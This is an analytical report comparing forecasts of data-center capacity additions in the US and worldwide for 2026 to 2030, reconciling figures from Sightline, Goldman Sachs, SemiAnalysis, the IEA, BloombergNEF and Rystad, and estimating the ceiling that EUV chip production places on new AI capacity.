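The claim that half of the 2026 capacity would be late came from Sightline Climate, a market research firm that renamed itself Currence in June 2026. In February, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) described the firm's database of 777 large data centers, with a combined planned capacity of 190 GW. Developers planned to open at least 16 GW of it during 2026, at about 140 sites. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Since a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, Wang expected that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW would not open by the end of the year.

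The 16 GW is a global figure, according to a Sightline Climate (2026) press release. In April, Bloomberg (2026) cited the firm's US estimate of up to 12 GW, a third of it under construction. The two totals are compatible, but later coverage often confused them. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) used the 12 GW figure, although Sightline had predicted delays, not cancellations. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, applied both the 16 GW and the 30 to 50% delay forecast to the US. In July, Patrizio (2026) repeated the same figures, by then five months old, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

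Goldman Sachs's commodities researchers used schedules from Aterio, a data company that tracks permits, construction and satellite images for individual sites. According to their report, *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), about 72% of the data centers due to open within four quarters had historically opened on time. The researchers assumed a rate of 60% for the following year and about 50% over two years. They counted 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast another 11.5 GW for the rest of the year. The total, which they give as 13.6 GW, would be 60% more than the 8.5 GW added in 2025. They expected 36.3 GW in 2027.

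Although Goldman's published summary calls the 13.6 GW "scheduled", the figure must already include the discount, because it equals the first-quarter total plus the discounted forecast. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge* (2026) confirms this. Developers had planned about 19 GW for the last three quarters (11.5 GW divided by 60%), so the full schedule for 2026 was about 21 GW.

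SemiAnalysis had the highest forecast and said it had hardly changed. Over six months, Knuhtsen and colleagues had revised their end-of-2026 figures for North America by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation. These percentages may refer to total capacity at the end of the year, in which case they would understate the revisions to annual additions. For example, if a category adds 10 GW during the year and ends it with 30 GW, a 5% change in the total is a 15% change in the additions.

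| Estimate | Coverage | Planned for 2026 | Expected to open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | Sites over 50 MW announced since 2024, world | 16 GW | 8–11 GW |
| Sightline, US part | The same, US only | 12 GW | 6–8 GW |
| Goldman Sachs, May | US data centers in Aterio's data | about 21 GW | 13.6 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, June | US data centers | not published | 21 GW |

The US range for Sightline applies its worldwide delay rate to the 12 GW.

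### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap arises because Sightline includes only data centers larger than 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity in 2025. Goldman counted 8.5 GW that year in the United States alone, so Sightline's data must leave out a lot. If the US accounted for three-quarters of Sightline's 2025 total, as it did for the capacity planned for 2026, Sightline counted about 4.5 GW there, just over half of Goldman's figure.

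The two estimates are close once adjusted for coverage. If Sightline also captured about half of the US plans for 2026, the full total would be roughly 23 GW instead of 12 GW, close to the 21 GW in Goldman's data. If 30 to 50% of that is delayed, 11 to 16 GW remains, a range that includes Goldman's forecast of 13.6 GW. The two firms seem to agree on how reliable the schedules are and differ mainly in how many data centers they track.

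SemiAnalysis's forecast is harder to reconcile with Goldman's. It forecasts 21 GW, the amount Goldman would expect if every data center opened on time, yet SemiAnalysis says it has already removed unrealistic projects. SemiAnalysis may track more sites, expect fewer delays or measure power differently. At the historical delivery rate of 72%, Goldman's forecast would be 16 GW. If Goldman's figures are IT power and SemiAnalysis's are facility power, that 16 GW is equivalent to 20 GW of facility power. Modest differences in method could therefore explain nearly all of the gap, but neither firm publishes enough detail to show whether they do.

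Knuhtsen and colleagues blame the headlines on forecasters who use AI tools to collect announcements and take them at face value. They point to Cloudburst, a planned 1.2 GW campus in Texas that aimed to have 50 MW running in 2026, though some public estimates had assigned all 1.2 GW to that year. Another developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no construction. A forecaster who counts such sites as 2026 capacity will later report a large delay. SemiAnalysis never expected them to open in 2026, so it does not have to revise its forecast.

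This criticism is only partly fair to Sightline. The firm doesn't treat announcements as certain, and it warned that most of the capacity announced for 2026 showed no sign of construction. In June its co-founders, Zou and Taylor, wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that roughly half of the announced US capacity would never be built. Both firms discount early-stage projects heavily. Sightline includes them in the year's plans and then predicts that many will be late, whereas SemiAnalysis leaves them out.

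Sightline's count of capacity under construction looks too low. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), most of the 5 GW it counted was in the US, while SemiAnalysis found that two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Sightline's includes only sites due in 2026, and Sims reports that Sightline counted up to 10 GW more for 2027. But Sightline's own forecast that 50 to 70% of the 16 GW would open on time also suggests an undercount, because 3 to 6 GW would have to come from sites where Sightline saw no construction in February. Those sites would have to be built unusually fast, unless many were already further along than Sightline's data showed.

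Analysts also disagree about when a data center counts as open. Epoch AI notes that some companies use the date when a site first draws power and others use the date when its computers start working. A delay changes an annual total only if it moves the opening past December 31. xAI's Colossus 2, for example, reached 1 GW months late but before the end of November, so the delay didn't push any of that capacity into 2027.

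Late projects also add to the next year's total. Suppose a third of each year's planned capacity opens one year late and plans grow by 50% a year. Each year's additions are then two-thirds of that year's plan plus a third of the previous year's, which equals 89% of that year's plan. A 33% delay rate therefore reduces annual additions by only 11%. Cancellations have a larger effect because the capacity never arrives.

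Past delay rates agree more closely than the forecasts do. Goldman's record implies that about 28% of data centers missed their date, and Sightline found that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 slipped. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that slow construction will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year. Forecast delay rates of 40 or 50% for 2026 therefore assume that conditions are worse than usual. They may be, given the shortages of electrical equipment, but past delays alone don't show this.

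### Connection requests and announced projects

Developers that want grid power join a queue of connection requests at the local utility or grid operator. By April 2026 the queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, included requests from data centers and other large customers for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for about 357 GW, or over 87% of the total. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of the data-center requests to be "phantom" demand, which would leave about 46 GW of real projects.

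Queues grow this long because a request commits the developer to very little. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions for one project and go ahead only at the best site, so the same data center may appear in several queues. New or inexperienced developers may also apply before they have customers or financing. The national queue grew from just over 500 GW in December 2025 to more than 1,000 GW by mid-2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 hardly changed over those six months, because most of the new requests did not affect what could open that year.

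Texas has made it harder to submit speculative requests. Senate Bill 6 requires developers to show that they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts when the grid is short of power. SemiAnalysis reports that speculative filings slowed afterward. The fee is tiny next to the cost of a data center. Patel puts the computing equipment alone at $40 to 50 billion per gigawatt. Virginia's rules for contracts signed from January 2027 are much stricter. According to Rystad Energy, customers will have to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site.

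Announced projects are a somewhat better guide than connection requests, but they still far overstate how much capacity will be built. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026) reports that the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW in the US project pipeline at the end of 2025. A third of that was in active development. Newer developers accounted for 39% of the pipeline, much of it in a few very large speculative projects.

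How much to discount developers' plans depends on how far ahead they are. Rystad Energy counts 300 GW of US capacity that developers plan to open between 2027 and 2030, and expects 121 GW of it to open. It expects 72 of the 109 GW planned for 2027–28 (66%), but 49 of the 191 GW planned for 2029–30 (26%). Annual additions would therefore fall from about 36 GW in 2027–28 to about 25 GW in 2029–30, while SemiAnalysis expects them to keep rising. Forecasts based on today's projects tend to understate later years because they leave out projects that developers haven't yet announced, as Goldman Sachs says of its own forecast.

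### Local moratoriums

Local opposition has led some governments to stop issuing permits for data centers. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for these moratoriums, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted them. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that none of the moratoriums affected a data center that was past the early stages. Maine came close to a statewide ban before the governor vetoed it, but developers were planning less than 5 MW there. Opposition can still delay a well-funded project, and it is one reason SemiAnalysis pushed back its forecast for the opening of an Oracle campus in New Mexico to 2029.

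The risk grew later in the year when the restrictions reached Texas, the largest market. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data center permits in September and resumed on November 17, but a separate pause on grid approvals continued. The governor-elect has promised a new moratorium from January. Rystad Energy expects it to delay about 3 GW if it lasts until September 2027, and more than 10 GW if it lasts another year. Even then, the country would end 2029 with about 170 GW installed, only 7 GW less than otherwise, and most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030.

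The effect is small because most of the data centers due soon already have their permits. Rystad Energy estimates that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects still needs approval. About half of the capacity planned for 2027–28 is under construction or already has a roof. A long moratorium would do more damage to plans for 2029 and 2030. Patel took the threat more seriously in his August interview than his firm's analysts had in June. He warned that restrictions in Texas and other states would reduce supply and raise costs.

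### What had opened by late 2026

The best test of the three estimates would be a list of every US data center that started operating in 2026. SemiAnalysis and Sightline each have much of that information, but they sell it, SemiAnalysis to customers including hyperscalers, chip companies and investors, and Sightline to customers including utilities, banks and equipment makers. Both firms therefore benefit from a reputation for seeing what others miss, and outsiders can't check most of their work. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that "the full stack is not disclosed publicly". They count as a success their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. In June the prediction matched CoreWeave's own target, but nobody could yet know whether it was right. Their 2025 warning about delays at a Core Scientific site in Texas, based partly on images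 of buildings without cooling units, is better evidence of skill. Epoch AI publishes its data and code but covers fewer sites.

Public evidence for late 2026 is indirect. Epoch AI's data suggest that the world had 45 to 50 GW of AI facility power by the end of November, up from about 24 GW in operation at the end of 2025, an increase of 21 to 26 GW in eleven months. If three-quarters of that increase was in the United States, the US added 16 to 20 GW for AI alone, which is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast and above Goldman's. But if the late-2026 total is off by a third, the US increase could be anywhere from about 6 to 29 GW, a range that includes all three estimates.

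The International Energy Agency's count is narrower but relies less on chip sales. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency tracked 93 AI data centers worldwide with an inferred capacity of 17 GW in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier. If capacity grew at a steady rate, these sites had about 5.4 GW in September 2025 and added nearly 12 GW over the following year. That exceeds the 8 to 11 GW that Sightline's figures imply for 2026, but the agency measures potential capacity, some of which may not yet be in use.

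Figures for the data centers that hyperscalers own support the same conclusion. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), from a Greek technology news site, cites the research firm DatacenterHawk as finding that hyperscalers' owned capacity worldwide rose from 30 GW in 2025 to 39 GW by the third quarter of 2026. Their leased capacity rose from 37 to 52 GW, but leasing is a poor measure of openings because the firm's colocation totals include space rented before it is built. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that a record 18 GW was leased worldwide in the third quarter alone, of which InfoCom attributes 13.5 GW to North America.

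Goldman's first-quarter count is the only direct measure of US openings in 2026 among these sources, and it is less favorable to SemiAnalysis. After opening 2.2 GW in the first quarter, the US needed to average 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter to reach Goldman's forecast, or 6.3 GW, nearly three times the first-quarter pace, to reach 21 GW. Openings may well have accelerated that much, since SemiAnalysis expected deliveries to rise through the year. Aterio's data may also miss some sites. US additions of 14 to 21 GW in 2026 seem much more likely than 6 to 8 GW, but it isn't yet possible to tell from public data whether Goldman or SemiAnalysis was closer.

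## The lower forecasts of the IEA and BloombergNEF

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and BloombergNEF both expect much slower growth than SemiAnalysis. In the IEA's central outlook, the world adds about 90 GW of AI data-center capacity by the end of 2030, or a little over 20 GW a year. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects 90 to 100 GW in 2029 alone. BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 118 GW of data centers of every kind in 2030, while SemiAnalysis's forecast implies about 280 GW. Both lower forecasts are roughly what would happen if the pace of 2026 continued until 2030.

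### The IEA's outlook to 2030

The data-center figures in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on November 19, come from the report's central case, which the IEA describes in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026). The world has about 120 GW of data centers of all types, nearly 80% of it in China, the European Union and the United States, according to *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The IEA expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, with over three-quarters of it for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the share as 75%. The share applies only to the added capacity, as TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* makes clear, so the AI part is about 90 GW, or about 22 GW a year over the four years and a few weeks left in the decade.

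According to POWER's *The Age of Electricity and 5 Other Forces*, the Stated Policies Scenario includes policies that governments have adopted or announced, but doesn't assume that governments will meet their targets. The Current Policies Scenario assumes that policies don't change, and the Net Zero scenario works back from an emissions goal for 2050. In 2026 the IEA added two cases about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. One covers extra measures that governments are considering, and the other is a test of whether the world could cope without shipping through the strait.

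These scenarios differ in their assumptions about energy policy, not about demand for computing or the supply of chips, so the spread between them is a poor guide to the uncertainty about data centers. In the 2025 edition, total electricity demand grew by nearly the same amount to 2035 in the Stated Policies and Current Policies scenarios. The IEA warned that none of its scenarios is a forecast (*In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, 2025). Most press coverage treats the central scenario as one anyway, and it is the closest thing to a forecast that the agency publishes.

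The IEA's data-center model relies mainly on the number of servers sold worldwide each year. A model of this kind adds each year's sales to the stock, subtracts retired servers, and multiplies the rest by the power per server, the average level of use and an allowance for cooling. The stock of servers with AI chips has grown 18-fold since 2020, or about 60% a year. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that in April 2026 the IEA expected the electricity use of AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. That is 25% a year, so the forecast assumes that growth will slow sharply.

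The slowdown doesn't come from a low estimate of AI's current electricity use. The Eco-Business article reports the IEA's totals for all data centers as 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that AI use will triple and conventional use will grow by 40% over those years. Together, these figures imply that AI used about 170 TWh in 2025 and would use about 510 TWh in 2030. The 2025 figure is an average of 19 GW, which is higher than Epoch AI's chip-sales data would suggest for that year.

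Converting the IEA's terawatt-hours into gigawatts of capacity also requires an assumption about how much of that capacity data centers use. *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that AI data centers will use an extra 350 TWh a year within four years. That is an average of 40 GW, less than half of the IEA's 90 GW of new AI capacity. Part of the gap is due to capacity that opens during 2030 and runs for only part of that year. After allowing for this, the IEA's numbers imply that AI data centers use about half of their capacity on average. Assuming 70% instead would convert the 350 TWh into about 60 GW, a third less than the IEA's figure.

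### Satellite counts and grid delays

The IEA checks its model against its satellite count of 93 large AI sites. Their combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete. The remaining 33 GW is more than a third of the 90 GW that the IEA expects for AI worldwide by 2030. Developers are already building or expanding these sites, so much of that capacity could open well before the end of the decade. That would leave 57 GW for everything else, including smaller data centers and large projects that haven't started.

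Part of the tenfold growth probably comes from a change in what the IEA counts. In the spring of 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that such sites had "more than tripled" in 18 months. Tripling from 2 GW would have brought them to 6 GW by the spring, with another 11 GW added by September. Building that much in about six months is unlikely. The agency may have added sites to its list, and the later figure is for potential capacity.

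The IEA's 2025 analysis, cited in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the capacity planned worldwide for 2030. The IEA does not publish the percentage by which it lowers its own 2030 figure to account for grid delays. In its 2026 report, the agency notes that developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland plan far more capacity than the peak load their grids can now support, and it expects some of these data centers never to open. It also says that shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment "moderate our outlook" (quoted in Asianet Newsable).

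Grid delays alone don't explain why the IEA's forecast is so low. If the IEA started with 150 GW of new capacity and cut 20% for these delays to get 120 GW, then without that cut AI additions would be about 28 GW a year instead of 22 GW. That is still well under half of what SemiAnalysis expects for 2027 through 2029. The rest of the difference must come from the IEA's assumptions about servers and other equipment.

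### BloombergNEF's forecast and its chip scenario

BloombergNEF builds its US forecast from announced projects and the time developers usually take to finish them. In July 2026 it forecast 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. McKinsey's model gives a similar 121 GW of IT power in 2030, according to ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*. McKinsey's figure must cover only the United States, because the whole world already has about 120 GW.

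Development times have a large effect on the forecast. BloombergNEF estimates that the largest cloud companies take 5.3 years from the start of planning to open a data center, and other developers take 8.4 years. Most of the difference comes before construction, which takes both groups two to three years. At those speeds, a project a smaller developer began planning in 2026 would open in 2034. Unless developers become much faster, nearly all the capacity forecast for 2030 must therefore come from projects already under way in 2026.

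The forecast also depends on power. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-center demand in one year. If that rate doesn't rise, developers will need 48 GW of gas plants at their own sites by 2035 to meet the forecast. From these figures it is possible to work out the starting point:

- Capacity in 2035: 194 GW
- Connected to the grid in 2026–2035: 10 years × 10 GW = 100 GW
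- Supplied by on-site gas: 48 GW
- Already installed at the end of 2025: 194 − 100 − 48 = 46 GW

The result, 46 GW, is close to the 45 GW that Goldman Sachs's forecast implies for the same date. Reaching 118 GW in 2030 would require adding 72 GW over five years, or about 14 GW a year. The grid would connect 50 GW of that at its record rate, and on-site power would have to supply the other 22 GW.

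BloombergNEF paired this forecast with a second scenario, based on the AI chip sales expected by Bloomberg Intelligence, a sister research group. It estimates that if chip sales were the only limit on construction, up to 325 GW of capacity would be added worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW (64%) in the United States.

BloombergNEF's published summary doesn't include its conversion from chips to gigawatts. Using the ratios from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, ten million chips rated at 1,000 watts each would need about 22 GW of facility power. Converting dollar sales to gigawatts requires a price per gigawatt. At Patel's $40 to 50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion of sales would fill 20 to 25 GW of data centers. An error in the price or in the power per chip causes a roughly proportional error in the total.

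BloombergNEF expects the United States to add 144 GW, which is 63 GW less than the 207 GW in the chip scenario over the same period, and it attributes the difference to energy constraints. The chip scenario includes only AI servers, while the forecast includes every kind of data center, so the real shortfall is larger, as BloombergNEF acknowledges. It expects AI to use more than half of US capacity. A straight line between its figures for 2030 and 2035 gives a total of about 164 GW in 2033. If AI used 55 to 70% of that, or 90 to 115 GW, the shortfall for AI alone would be roughly 90 to 120 GW.

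A chip forecast also leaves out what happens to old chips. When an operator replaces a rack of them with new chips that draw the same power, the sale adds computing capacity but no gigawatts. BloombergNEF lists four ways the gap could close: operators replace old chips faster, buyers put more chips outside the United States, buyers purchase fewer chips than expected, or developers build data centers and power plants at unprecedented rates. The first three would close the gap without any more power in the United States, so a 63 GW gap doesn't mean that 63 GW of chips will sit in warehouses.

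### An estimate from disclosed plans

Researchers can also add up companies' disclosed plans without forecasting chip sales. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses an inventory of 9,946 data centers compiled from company websites, government records, utility filings and similar sources. The researchers found direct evidence of AI equipment at 181 candidate sites, then used a machine-learning model to identify others with similar power capacity, rack density and cooling. They gave doubtful sites partial weight and discounted planned ones according to how far along they were.

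The inventory has 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, close to the 13 GW that Epoch AI's chip sales data imply. It has only 48.5 GW for 2030, including 35.3 GW in the United States. Epoch AI's data suggest that the world reached about 48.5 GW in late 2026. The IEA's 93 sites would also slightly exceed that total once complete, even though Xie and colleagues also include smaller sites.

Like other forecasts based on today's projects, this one is probably too low for 2029 and 2030. It also depends on public evidence, which is scarce in some countries. China accounts for only 2.5 GW of the 2030 total, about 5%, but it had 15% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset. The four largest campuses account for 10.1 GW, so delays at a few sites would change the total noticeably. The 48.5 GW figure is best treated as a low estimate of what companies had already publicly committed to.

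### What separates these figures from SemiAnalysis's

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Average GW added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AI, world | 2025–2030 | 6 |
| BloombergNEF forecast | All data centers, US | 2026–2030 | 14 |
| IEA | AI, world | late 2026–2030 | 22 |
| IEA | All data centers, world | late 2026–2030 | 29 |
| BloombergNEF chip scenario | AI, world | 2023–2033 | about 30 |
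| SemiAnalysis | All data centers, US | 2027–2030 | about 54 |
| SemiAnalysis | AI, world | 2027–2029 | 70–73 |

Some of the figures aren't directly comparable. BloombergNEF's chip scenario starts in 2023, when the industry was far smaller, which lowers its average. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that the world had 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, nearly all of it sold since 2023. Subtracting that from BloombergNEF's total leaves 295 GW, or about 37 GW a year over the remaining eight years. It is also unclear which figures measure IT power and which measure facility power. If BloombergNEF's 118 GW is IT power, the facility figure is about 148 GW, still about half of SemiAnalysis's 280 GW. The same adjustment would raise the IEA's AI additions from 22 to about 28 GW a year.

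Publication dates explain even less. BloombergNEF published its forecast between SemiAnalysis's June articles and Patel's August interview, and the IEA's report came out months later. A different treatment of old buildings is also unlikely to explain much of the gap with the IEA. AI servers can move into space that conventional servers vacate, but the IEA expects conventional data centers to use 40% more electricity by 2030, so they probably won't free up much space.

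Most of the remaining difference is real disagreement, starting with chip supply. Adding Patel's figures for 2026 through 2029 to Epoch AI's 30 GW gives 270 to 280 GW at the end of 2029. Another year at that pace would bring the total above 325 GW in 2030, a level that BloombergNEF's chip scenario reaches three years later. BloombergNEF calls that scenario an upper bound, which holds only if Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of chip sales is right. SemiAnalysis expects chip factories to supply much more.

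On power, BloombergNEF and SemiAnalysis differ mainly about on-site generation. BloombergNEF's forecast requires 48 GW of on-site gas over ten years, while SemiAnalysis expects US data centers to buy more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment each year by 2029. Grid connections at their record rate would supply less than a fifth of the 54 GW a year that SemiAnalysis expects, so nearly all the growth it forecasts beyond BloombergNEF's depends on that equipment arriving and working.

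The forecasts also imply very different amounts of spending. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA expects another $4 trillion of investment connected with data centers by 2030, including buildings, chips and energy equipment, or $1 trillion a year over four years. Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the world to add 210 to 220 GW in 2027 through 2029. At his price per gigawatt, the computing equipment alone would cost $8 to 11 trillion, or about $3 trillion or more a year. The industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, so the IEA's forecast implies that spending will stay near its present level, while Patel's would require it to roughly triple.

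### How earlier forecasts compare with outcomes

The IEA's record on data centers' total electricity use is good so far. In 2025, it estimated that they had used 415 TWh in 2024 and projected 945 TWh for 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate would have put 2025 use at about 476 TWh, and the agency now estimates 485 TWh. This is a weak test because nobody meters all the world's data centers, and the IEA made both the projection and the estimate used to check it. Gartner's separate figure of 565 TWh for 2026 is close to the 555 TWh on the IEA's April 2026 path.

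A forecast of data centers' total electricity use can be within a few percent even if it badly underestimates AI additions for a year or two, because conventional data centers still account for most of the total. The IEA's projection for 2030 has hardly changed, rising from 945 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in April 2026 and 1,000 TWh in November. Yet capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise by another 75% in 2026, according to the IEA. A stable projection makes sense if bottlenecks limit growth, because more spending would then add little capacity before 2030. If suppliers expand production in response to the spending, the projection will be too low.

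BloombergNEF has changed its forecast far more. Its July figure for 2030 was 52% higher than its December 2025 figure, which must have been about 78 GW. Reaching 78 GW from a base of 46 GW meant adding only about 6 GW a year, less than the 8.5 GW that Goldman Sachs counted in 2025, so the December forecast was too low from the start unless construction was about to slow down. The July forecast requires about 14 GW a year, close to the 13.6 GW that Goldman expects for 2026.

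BloombergNEF raised its forecast mainly because the pipeline of announced US projects had grown by 101 GW since December. The forecast for 2030 rose by about 40 GW and the one for 2035 by about 88 GW. A forecast that follows announcements will keep rising as long as developers announce projects faster than they finish them, and it could fall substantially if they started to cancel projects.

Judging by other forecasts, BloombergNEF may have to raise its figure again. Goldman expects the United States to add 36.3 GW in 2027, and Rystad Energy expects about 36 GW a year in 2027–28. Both figures already allow for delays. Each is more than twice BloombergNEF's average and higher than the 29 GW a year that the IEA expects worldwide for data centers of all kinds.

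### The case for caution

BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center were developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined 87 GW. Even experienced developers are attempting much larger sites than before. Among the 100 largest projects, the median project was 8.7 times the size of anything its developer had previously delivered, compared with 2.1 times in early 2015. Past completion rates come mostly from smaller projects, so they may overstate how many of these large ones will be completed.

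On-site power may also arrive later than developers hope. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many of the planned gas projects as early-stage, with technical and financial problems still to solve. One problem is that generators may struggle to follow the rapid swings in AI data centers' power use. According to Portfolio, the IEA reported in November that late turbine deliveries would probably delay most of the gas plants planned for data centers until the 2030s. If so, the grid would have to connect far more than 10 GW a year to meet SemiAnalysis's forecast.

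The timing of these problems makes the lower forecasts more plausible for 2029 and 2030 than for the next two years. Many of the data centers due in 2027 and 2028 are already under construction, so a US average of 14 GW a year looks too low for that period. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2030 requires on-site generation and capital spending to grow several-fold. Rystad Energy, which is much more optimistic than BloombergNEF about the next two years, expects US additions to fall to about 25 GW a year in 2029–30. That would still give the US about 170 GW or more in 2030, well above BloombergNEF's forecast and far below SemiAnalysis's.

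## The limit from chip production

SemiAnalysis expects far more chips than BloombergNEF does, but it also sees a limit on how many chips factories can make. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Patel put that limit at about 200 GW of new AI capacity a year by 2030, based on the number of EUV machines that will exist by then. This assumes that every EUV machine is used for AI chips, which Patel doesn't expect because chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers need the same machines.

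### From wafers to gigawatts

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then add or remove material according to the pattern. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which prints finer patterns than older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Labels such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" refer to successive generations of manufacturing, each of which fits more transistors into the same area than the last. A 3 nm wafer needs about 70 rounds of lithography, including about 20 that use EUV, called EUV passes.

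Patel's calculation starts with the wafers needed for 1 GW of data centers that run Rubin, the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell chips:

- 55,000 wafers at 3 nm × 20 passes = 1.1 million EUV passes
- 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers: about 0.9 million passes
- Total for 1 GW: 2 million passes
- One machine: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime ≈ 590,000 passes a year
- Machines needed to make 1 GW of chips a year: 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5
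- Machines in 2030: 250 to 300 already installed, plus 70 in 2026 rising to 100 in 2030 ≈ 700
- Ceiling: 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

Each memory wafer needs only four or five EUV passes, but a gigawatt of data-center capacity requires so many memory wafers that they account for around 40% of the total EUV passes. The 200 GW ceiling probably refers to IT power, the measure SemiAnalysis normally uses. If so, it is equivalent to about 250 GW of facility power.

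OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. That is about a quarter of the ceiling, a share Patel considered reasonable for OpenAI. He was more struck that three and a half EUV machines sell for about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of computing equipment they help make each year costs about $50 billion.

### How reliable the inputs are

The figure of 55,000 wafers agrees with other SemiAnalysis estimates, although this is not an independent check because the figure also comes from a SemiAnalysis model. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates that about 109,000 wafers at 3 nm would make 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 GPUs, and each would account for 2.8 kilowatts of the gigawatt. That is twice the 1.4 kilowatts of IT power for an H100 and its share of the cluster,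 which is a plausible increase over two generations.

Older chips needed far fewer wafers per gigawatt. A gigawatt of H100s takes about 26,000 wafers if each wafer yields 28 chips, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI counted only GPUs, while Rubin systems also use 3 nm wafers for their main processors and network chips. The ratio depends on chip design and will change again before 2030. A chip that draws more power per square centimeter would raise the limit in gigawatts without necessarily adding as much computing capacity.

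The number of EUV passes may also rise. According to Patel, lithography's share of the cost of a memory wafer has grown from the low teens to the high teens and will probably pass 20%. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would sharply reduce the EUV passes needed per bit. This would require new equipment throughout their factories, so it is unlikely to reduce the need for EUV much by 2030.

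Machine speed is by far the most uncertain input. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives a rated speed of 230 wafers an hour for ASML's current model and 260 for the one due in early 2027. Patel used 75. If every machine ran at 230, the ceiling would be more than 600 GW. But rated speeds apply to the newest machines under favorable conditions. Older machines are slower, and layers that need more light take longer.

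TSMC's output suggests that Patel's speed of 75 wafers an hour is closer to the truth. Its 3 nm factories could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). At 20 EUV passes per wafer, that is about 40 million passes a year. This would take a quarter of the capacity of the world's installed EUV machines if they ran at 75 wafers an hour, but only 8% if they ran at 230, which seems too low for the main production lines of the largest maker of advanced chips. An average of 100 or even 120 wafers an hour is still possible, which would put the ceiling at 270 to 320 GW.

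The 90% uptime figure looks reasonable. Tom's Hardware reports that availability is approaching 90% even for ASML's newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns and are in only a few factories so far.

### How many machines ASML can make

The figure of 100 machines a year by 2030 is Patel's, and ASML's own plans are now more ambitious. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said that it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines that year and planned to add 30% for 2027. It was also looking into adding another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware works this out as about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early. (If both increases are percentages of the 2026 figure, the 2028 total is about 104.)

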